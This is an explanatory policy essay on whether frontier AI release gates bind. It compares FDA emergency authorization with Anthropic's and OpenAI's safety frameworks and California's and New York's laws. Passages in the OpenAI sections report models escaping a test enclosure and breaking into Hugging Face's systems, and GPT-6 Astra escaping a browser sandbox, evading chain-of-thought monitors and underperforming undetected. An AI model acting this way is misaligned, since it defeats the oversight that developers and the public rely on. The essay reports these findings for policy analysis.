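# Whether binding release gates on frontier AI exist to be suspended

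## What a binding release gate is and what suspending one would mean

A release gate is a condition that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer must meet before making a model available outside the company. Some developers set such conditions for themselves. Governments can also write them into law, as they did long ago for medicines and aircraft, and by 2026 several had passed rules on the most capable AI models.

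What those rules hold back matters because, in many accounts of an AI catastrophe, a government or company under pressure from a war or a race with a rival waives the approval that a powerful model would normally need. That scenario is possible only if such an approval is required. If a model does need an official's consent, anyone worried about the scenario should watch the emergency clause and want it to be narrow and hard to use quietly. If a model needs nobody's consent, there is no requirement to suspend in a crisis. The dangerous release can then happen on an ordinary day without breaking or bending any rule, and the worried person's first job is to get a gate established.

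A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. The term has no single legal meaning, and each law sets its own threshold, usually for the computing power used to train the model. *Release* means making a model available outside the developer, whether to a few chosen partners or to everyone. *Internal use* is the developer's use of its own model before release or without releasing it. A release gate does not cover internal use, which leaves a gap if the feared harm starts inside the company.

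### Four tests for a binding gate

The strong kind of gate is what the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, both at Harvard, call *approval regulation*. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go further. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for frontier AI, under which a firm could not legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval.

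A *binding gate*, as the later sections apply the term to AI rules, asks a little less than that, since it leaves open what evidence the regulator must use. It has to pass four tests:

1. The law forbids release by default, so that without a positive decision the model stays where it is.
2. Someone other than the developer makes the decision.
3. The decision comes before release.
4. The law punishes a developer that releases anyway.

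Some cases are hard to classify. If a law makes the developer hire an outside auditor, the auditor counts as the decider only if a bad audit stops the release. If the developer can disagree with the audit and release anyway, the developer is still deciding. A rule that treats silence as consent can also be a gate. Under US rules for clinical trials, for example, a company may generally start testing a new drug on people thirty days after filing its plans unless the regulator objects. This is a looser gate, but still a gate, because the regulator can say no. If the developer can release thirty days after filing a notice regardless of any objections, the rule is only a waiting period.

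Carpenter and Ezell argue for a veto, even though testing and publicity might achieve much of the same effect, because the veto and the power to require tests reinforce each other. A regulator that needs test results to decide can dictate how firms run the tests. Firms also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard for launching a product is probably higher than their own. Most of the system's cost comes from those experiments rather than the decision itself.

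### Weaker instruments that look like gates

Many rules resemble a gate but lack an important feature of one. The most common is the *self-assessed condition*, where the developer judges whether it has met the condition. A developer's published *safety framework*, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, usually contains several. The person who decides whether the model is safe enough works for the company that wants to sell it, even if the condition is strict, the developer applies it honestly, and the law punishes developers for ignoring it.

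A *disclosure duty* requires the developer to publish or report something about a model. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. It required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the US government, but it did not let officials block a release if the results alarmed them.

In a *voluntary review*, a government body tests the model before release because the developer has agreed to it. This looks much like a binding gate from outside, but the review does not prohibit release. A developer can decline it, or release the model despite a bad result, without breaking the law.

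A *recall power* lets the state restrict or withdraw a model after release. Drug regulators have this power as well as the veto, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that it makes the first approval reversible. How useful the power is depends on the product. A drug company can take back unused vials, but a developer can't take back a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can then copy and run them.

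The hardest case to pin down is *de facto approval*, where no law requires a government's consent but a developer does not dare release a model without it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued in July 2026 that the White House's executive order on frontier AI had not formally created an "FDA for AI" but might have done so in practice. It pointed to OpenAI's delayed rollout of a model after a reported White House request. Whether Cato was right about the order depends on the details of the cases, but the mechanism is plausible. Carpenter and Ezell note that even a profitable drug company behaves well toward its regulator, because its future income depends on products the regulator has yet to see. An AI developer with another model due in a few months, and perhaps a government contract to protect, has a similar reason to wait for approval. De facto approval can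 therefore stop a release as effectively as a statute, but because no formal rule exists, it can also end without anyone signing a waiver.

### A real gate with a real emergency exception

US drug approval is the usual comparison in this debate, and it is useful because its gate has an emergency exception that officials have used publicly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities* (2018), under most circumstances drugs, medical devices and biological products may go on the market only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has approved, cleared or licensed them.

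The U.S. Code's *Regulation of biological products* (2021) prohibits anyone from putting a biological product, such as a vaccine, into interstate commerce unless a licence for it is in effect. To get the licence, the maker must demonstrate that the product is safe, pure and potent. Selling without a licence is a crime that carries up to a year in prison. The rule meets all four tests because it prohibits sale by default, an outside agency decides whether to lift the prohibition, the agency decides before the sale, and violators face a penalty.

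The exception is section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, 2021), which covers medical products for use in emergencies. First, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Defense or HHS, depending on the threat, determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The HHS Secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. Only then can FDA, acting for the Secretary, authorize a particular product, and only if it finds that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective", that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.

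The COVID-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech went through both doors, the emergency one first.

| | Emergency use authorization | Full licence |
|---|---|---|
| Application | November 20, 2020 | May 18, 2021 |
| Decision | December 11, 2020 | August 23, 2021 |
| Time taken | 21 days | 97 days |
| Legal standard | Reasonable to believe it "may be effective"; benefits outweigh risks; no adequate approved alternative | Demonstrated to be safe, pure and potent |
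| Signed by | Rear Admiral Denise M. Hinton, FDA's chief scientist | Mary A. Malarkey and Marion F. Gruber, directors of two FDA offices for biological products |

Before Pfizer applied, the HHS Secretary had determined on February 4, 2020 that there was a public health emergency, and had issued the declaration covering drugs and biological products on March 27. FDA's advisory committee on vaccines met on December 10 and voted 17 to 4 in favour (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). Hinton signed the authorization the next evening.

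The legal bar for authorization was clearly lower. The legal scholars Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) quote FDA guidance under which "may be effective" requires less evidence than the ordinary standard of effectiveness. The evidence went well past that lower bar. The authorization letter, FDA (2020), rests on a randomized trial of about 44,000 people, with 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group against 162 in the placebo group, an effectiveness of 95%. The evidence was thinner on follow-up time, since FDA had safety data on 37,586 participants aged 16 and over but for a median of only two months after the second dose. In its later licensing letter, FDA (2021), the agency cited "known serious risks" of two kinds of heart inflammation and ordered six further studies of them.

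FDA loosened the standard of proof for one named product during the pandemic, which is not quite the same as the government suspending drug approval. On December 10, Pfizer still could not ship the vaccine, just as it could not have in an ordinary year, and an outside body still decided when it could. FDA also attached 25 conditions, including monthly safety reports and printed notice that it had not approved or licensed the vaccine. Section 564 would have let the agency relax its rules on good manufacturing practice as well, but Hinton's letter kept them in force.

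Congress required the exception to be documented publicly. The HHS Secretary must publish each declaration, and each authorization or revocation with the reasons for it, in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Notice of the Pfizer authorization appeared there on January 19, 2021. Vinayak Prasad, then head of FDA's biologics centre, revoked the authorization on August 27, 2025. In the revocation letter, FDA (2025), he gave as reasons that approved vaccines now existed for some of the people the authorization covered and that immunity had become widespread. He wrote that safety was not the basis for the decision. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) reprinted the letter in the Federal Register five weeks later.

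The exception still has weaknesses. The statute leaves decisions under section 564 to agency discretion, which in US law mostly prevents courts from reviewing them. An emergency declaration can also last for years. The HHS Secretary ended the March 2020 declaration only on June 29, 2026, and according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Termination of Declaration Authorizing Emergency Use of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the termination takes effect a year later, more than seven years after the declaration began. The exception is also not limited to pandemics. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, HHS opened it to painkillers for military casualties, including those injured by firearms and explosives.

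The vaccine case is useful here only as an example of an emergency waiver in a system that already required approval. It does not prove that AI should have an FDA, and Carpenter and Ezell themselves doubt that the model transfers easily. A drug regulator knows what the product is, roughly what can go wrong with it and who is making it, whereas frontier AI is hard even to define, nobody can put good probabilities on its harms, and the work is spread over many firms.

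### Five ways a check can lapse

A check can stop working in at least four ways other than a waiver, the one usually assumed in stories about suspended checks. The public is much more likely to find out about some of these ways than others.

A *waiver* is a decision, allowed by the rule itself, to let a case through without meeting the rule's condition. Officials cannot grant one without that authority. In a May 2021 notice, HHS and FDA stated that neither had authority to exempt new drugs from the approval requirement, citing court rulings from the 1970s. Whether a waiver leaves a public record depends on the law that allows it. Section 564 requires publication. More generally, *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, encourages agencies to set standards for waivers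 and seek public comment, but it is not binding. A footnote also excludes waivers that rest on powers delegated by the president under the Constitution, which are the kind a national emergency might produce.

*Non-enforcement* leaves the rule in place while officials decline to act on a breach. An agency may announce this as a policy, which creates a record, or it may do nothing, in which case outsiders may have to infer the lapse from the absence of penalties. In the leading US case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection, and the Supreme Court held that courts will not normally review a refusal to enforce.

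*Postponement* moves the date on which a rule starts to apply. For example, FDA pushed back the start of a rule on certain nonprescription drugs from March 21 to May 27, 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Seeks Input on Next COVID Vaccine Recipe for 2026*, a digest of regulatory notices. The date is usually part of the published rule, so changing it also leaves a record, but the change rarely makes news. For a gate that has not yet applied to anyone, repeated postponement can have the same effect as repeal, without anyone having to defend a decision to let a dangerous product through.

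*Amendment or repeal* changes or abolishes the rule itself. It is the most visible of the five because the new text is law and the government publishes it. Its speed depends on the kind of rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with a signature on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. Changing a statute requires a vote of the legislature, which in a crisis may take days or may never happen.

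A *developer's change to its own policy* can also remove a self-assessed condition without any official taking part. The people who write the policy are also under commercial pressure to release. The developer may announce and explain the change, or may just replace the document on its website. Unless a law or the policy itself requires notice, outsiders may have to find out what was removed by comparing the two versions, if somebody kept a copy of the old one.

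## Release rules that Anthropic and OpenAI set for themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish safety frameworks, and each company judges whether its own models meet the conditions. These conditions sometimes hold models back. OpenAI delayed a model for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic announced delays of its own that November. But the companies can rewrite the conditions, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold a model back regardless of what its competitors did.

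### How a safety framework works

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. Its rules on chemical and biological weapons show how the framework's parts fit together.

The process starts with a *capability threshold*, a description of a model ability that would call for extra protection. For these weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use one capable of catastrophic damage.

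Staff then test the model, and they have to try hard to draw out what it can do, because poor prompting can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. Since October 2024 it has asked instead for an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or signal danger too early. That worry is reasonable, but the change leaves outsiders with no published test whose result the company must accept.

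If the model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic applies safeguards. For these weapons, it uses its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. They include *classifiers* (separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for vetted users, bounties for people who find ways around the screening, and security measures against theft of the model's weights.

Every three to six months Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on its models, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. They tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust must approve a report only if Anthropic relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add little danger because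 other companies' models already pose the same danger.

The trust is the closest thing to an outsider in this process. According to Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus for its 2026 stock offering, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. After reading the prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even if the trust is as independent as Anthropic intends, the company doesn't normally need its approval to release a model.

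### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build protections. In its changelog, Anthropic describes this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under the 2025 text, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold but the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had found them sufficient. This already allowed some flexibility, since Anthropic promised only to reduce the interim risk "to acceptable levels" if it could not install the safeguards immediately.

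In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had broken some of its own rules in small ways during the first year, and its page of policy updates still includes the report (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, replaced some of the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy, and run one set of evaluations that was not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Some evaluations had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. This matters more than the missed deadline, because weak testing can make a dangerous model appear to fall below a threshold. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. Its remedies, which no one outside the company had to approve, included lengthening the interval between evaluations to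 six months and rewriting the ambiguous passages.

Later edits loosened the policy a little further. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the misuse it feared would come from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which doesn't require stealing a model. The argument may well be right, but the timing was awkward because eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

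Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite, came out on February 24, 2026. It sets out two lists for each threshold. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second contains more demanding measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The old requirement that risk be acceptable in absolute terms now belongs, roughly, to the second list.

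Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others keep training and releasing models with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the others. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused.

The argument is serious, and it is close to the one a government would make for waiving an approval during a race with a rival. Oddly, Anthropic removed its promise to pause before any crisis. The company wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, and it published the new text with an explanation.

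Two promises to delay survive in an appendix, and both depend on competitors and on a model being "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as having crossed its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
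- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Most people worry about a situation between these, a close race in which some competitors are careless. The policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay in that situation. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That freedom is useful to cautious managers but does not require anyone to pause.

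By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy, including the original, five of them that year. To its credit, it records the differences between versions and promises to publish each new one on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders can follow what changed. Under this promise, however, Anthropic does not have to give advance notice, and only the board, in consultation with the trust, has to approve a change.

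### A threshold that Anthropic has already met

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, the most consequential one in the policy. The threshold addresses the worry that AI systems will speed up the development of better ones until every other danger arrives too quickly to handle.

A developer can reach this threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or AI progress might double in pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that makes further acceleration seem likely. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If a company normally gets 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency in a year, a combined gain of 9 times, then at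 double the pace it would gain 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year. Doubling the output of researchers would not be enough, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

Applying the definition has been difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been met required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it revised the definition again to clarify that AI tools would not meet the threshold by merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. In its August 2026 Risk Report Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two.

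METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then checked that part of the report, with access to the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026), reports that METR calculated from figures in the private report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not quite been crossed.

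METR's access was unusual, and its review looks like a real check on Anthropic's reasoning, but the public can't repeat it. METR's wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR also had no power over what followed, and its disagreement with Anthropic did not stop anything.

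Anthropic changed its position five days later, in an amended prospectus filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on November 10. The company had concluded that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count expected acceleration.

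Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this stage, it plans to do ambitious security research, log its AI development comprehensively and have AI systems search the logs for trouble, check its models' behaviour systematically, and make stronger internal attempts to break its own safeguards. It must send a risk report on the results to at least one outside reviewer. These measures are substantial, and some may reduce the danger inside the company, which a release gate would not address. Still, anyone who remembered the 2023 promise might have expected Anthropic to halt at this threshold until the safeguards were ready.

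### The delays of November 2026

Anthropic did slow down twenty days later. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation on frontier AI and lists steps the company had taken voluntarily.

Anthropic delayed *pretraining* its next model, the first large stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, or how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay, and the company might extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

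Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. The company had also restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

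Finally, Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, commended the essay but was unimpressed by the training delay. The group's model projects that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is much smaller than six weeks mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model. If Anthropic kept it up through the whole period of rapid progress, the median delay would be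 about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

Amodei sees six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His assessment and Lifland's can both be right, because Amodei is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back and Lifland is measuring how much time the world gains. Neither measures the value of the security work that the delay was mainly for. If six weeks of that work prevents the theft of a model's weights, its value depends little on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

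One commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent the weeks of the pause refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably lead to a whistleblower. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees and may be able to check, but the public mostly has to rely on the company's account.

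The delays were meaningful, because Anthropic gave up time and probably revenue soon after its stock market debut, when investors were watching closely. They were also hard to predict from the company's published rules, since they went beyond what its commitments required. Mowshowitz had read the October prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own, and a month later it took some steps toward doing so. But because the delays were voluntary, Anthropic can also end them at its own discretion, and it will decide when its classifiers are good enough to resume releases.

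### OpenAI's "Critical" level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still structured more like a gate. It sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development, because a Critical model could do serious damage before anyone outside the company uses it. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

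A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 1, explains how the company reached that decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a private test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously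 unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of the protective layer that isolates web pages in a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

OpenAI then applied its rule, which slowed its work. Some of the slowing began after an accident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which models under test escaped their enclosure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of them. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved the isolation of its training systems and expanded monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, restarting the main one on August 28. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections.

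OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that even the ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days.

OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards worked came mostly from comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. OpenAI also planted tempting targets in a simulated test environment to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. These improvements are large, but the comparisons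 don't show whether they are enough for a model this capable. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, leaving those for other layers of protection to catch.

OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working, to catch unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on September 3, reported that Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. OpenAI advised caution in interpreting these results, because the testers had asked for the behaviour and Astra broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said it took the trend seriously.

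OpenAI itself weighed the better refusals against the worse monitoring. On September 1 it said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The full test results were to be published at launch. The US government also reviewed Astra under a voluntary arrangement, but OpenAI made the judgment that the model satisfied the Preparedness Framework. The framework's weakness is that it did not require a second opinion, though an outside reviewer might well have agreed with OpenAI.

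The April 2025 version also has a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its protections stricter than the other developer's. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its two September statements on Astra's safety.

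This clause is the closest thing in either company's rules to the emergency exception in US drug law, since it states a trigger and some conditions and requires public disclosure. In drug law, though, the maker applies and a government department decides. Under this clause, the company that wants to release the model would itself determine that the emergency exists, set the lower standard and find that its model meets it. OpenAI keeps its requirement and reserves the right to relax it if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic has dropped the requirement and listed the circumstances in which it would restore it. In a race with careless competitors, the two companies could end up applying similar standards.

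### The promise made in Seoul

Both companies had made a stronger promise to governments before either settled on these clauses. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were among sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The commitments contain no exception based on what competitors do.

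Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is hard to reconcile with that last promise. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to the measures it thinks necessary for safety unless others take them too, so it seems to have kept the Seoul thresholds but given up what was supposed to happen when a model crosses them. Anthropic could answer that it would still stop before the risk became intolerable. Amodei wrote in November that building AI safely is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a version of the Seoul promise in which the threshold depends on the chief executive's beliefs.

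OpenAI's handling of Astra fits the Seoul text better, because the company found that the model had crossed a threshold, added safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's clause on rivals fits less well, although its conditions are meant to stop the overall risk from rising.

Neither company can be shown to have broken the commitments in a legally significant way. The signatories chose their own thresholds and assess their own models against them. The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator or court can punish a company for abandoning them.

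### Whether reputation and liability make the promises bind

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that a promise can be effective without being law, because companies that break public promises lose staff and customers, and companies that cause harm end up in court. On this view, the frameworks bind well enough in practice, and a formal veto would delay releases without making them much safer.

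Amodei offers the best evidence on reputation. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and reports that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and it probably helps explain why several companies publish frameworks. Reputation also matters to investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business.

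Concern for its reputation did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, however. It did so in February, explained why, and listed its shares on the stock market in November. A company can usually protect its reputation by openly amending a promise before it has to break it. Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see, and they see little of the evidence behind a close decision. Public disapproval of an early release would also have to outweigh pressure from investors. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells them that its core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

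Liability works differently because it can make a developer pay for harm. A developer whose model helps someone cause a disaster may face lawsuits, and its own published framework could help the victims show that it knew what precautions to take. This gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary harms, but a weaker reason to prevent the largest ones, because no company can pay more than it owns. Lawsuits also come after the release, so a developer can weigh their expected cost but still decides for itself whether to release.

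Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't change this much. The company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Its board could still approve a release that it honestly believed served that purpose, and could use Anthropic's argument about careless competitors to justify the decision.

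So far, legal exposure has most clearly affected disclosure. A company that sells shares can face penalties for misleading investors about something important, and between October 26 and November 10, 2026, Anthropic revised its account of the automated-research threshold twice in its SEC filings. In the first version, it warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the last version, it disclosed that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors' rights therefore seem to have prompted a disclosure that the safety framework had not yet prompted, but they gave nobody a say over the models. California law may now give the frameworks themselves some force, since it requires large developers to follow the ones they publish, although Anthropic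 handles its obligations under that law in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Amodei does not claim that voluntary restraint is enough. The legislation proposed in the November essay would let the government block commercial releases, as well as internal training and use, when a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. The government would have to follow a defined procedure, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgments. Lifland disagrees with much of the essay but supports this part. Lifland expects many contested decisions, because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

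## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. Since January 1, 2026, it has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the state replaced it nine months later.

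SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier AI. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 and would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, keep the ability to shut them down promptly and undergo yearly outside audits, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

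### Which developers SB 53 covers

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

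SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model on its investors' money must publish a short report with each release and tell the state about serious incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

The law targets *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

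### Duties before, at and after release

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework before releasing a model. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the law sets no standard for that decision. A framework with very high thresholds and weak safeguards would satisfy the law as long as the developer published and followed it.

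The developer must publish a transparency report on its website at or before release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The system card that companies already publish with a new model can serve as the report. No state office has to receive or read the report before release. A developer that shares a model with outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it or help develop it does not need to publish a report yet.

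After release, a developer must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their own models, which a release gate would not. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are confidential. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and take serious concerns to the Attorney General or federal authorities.

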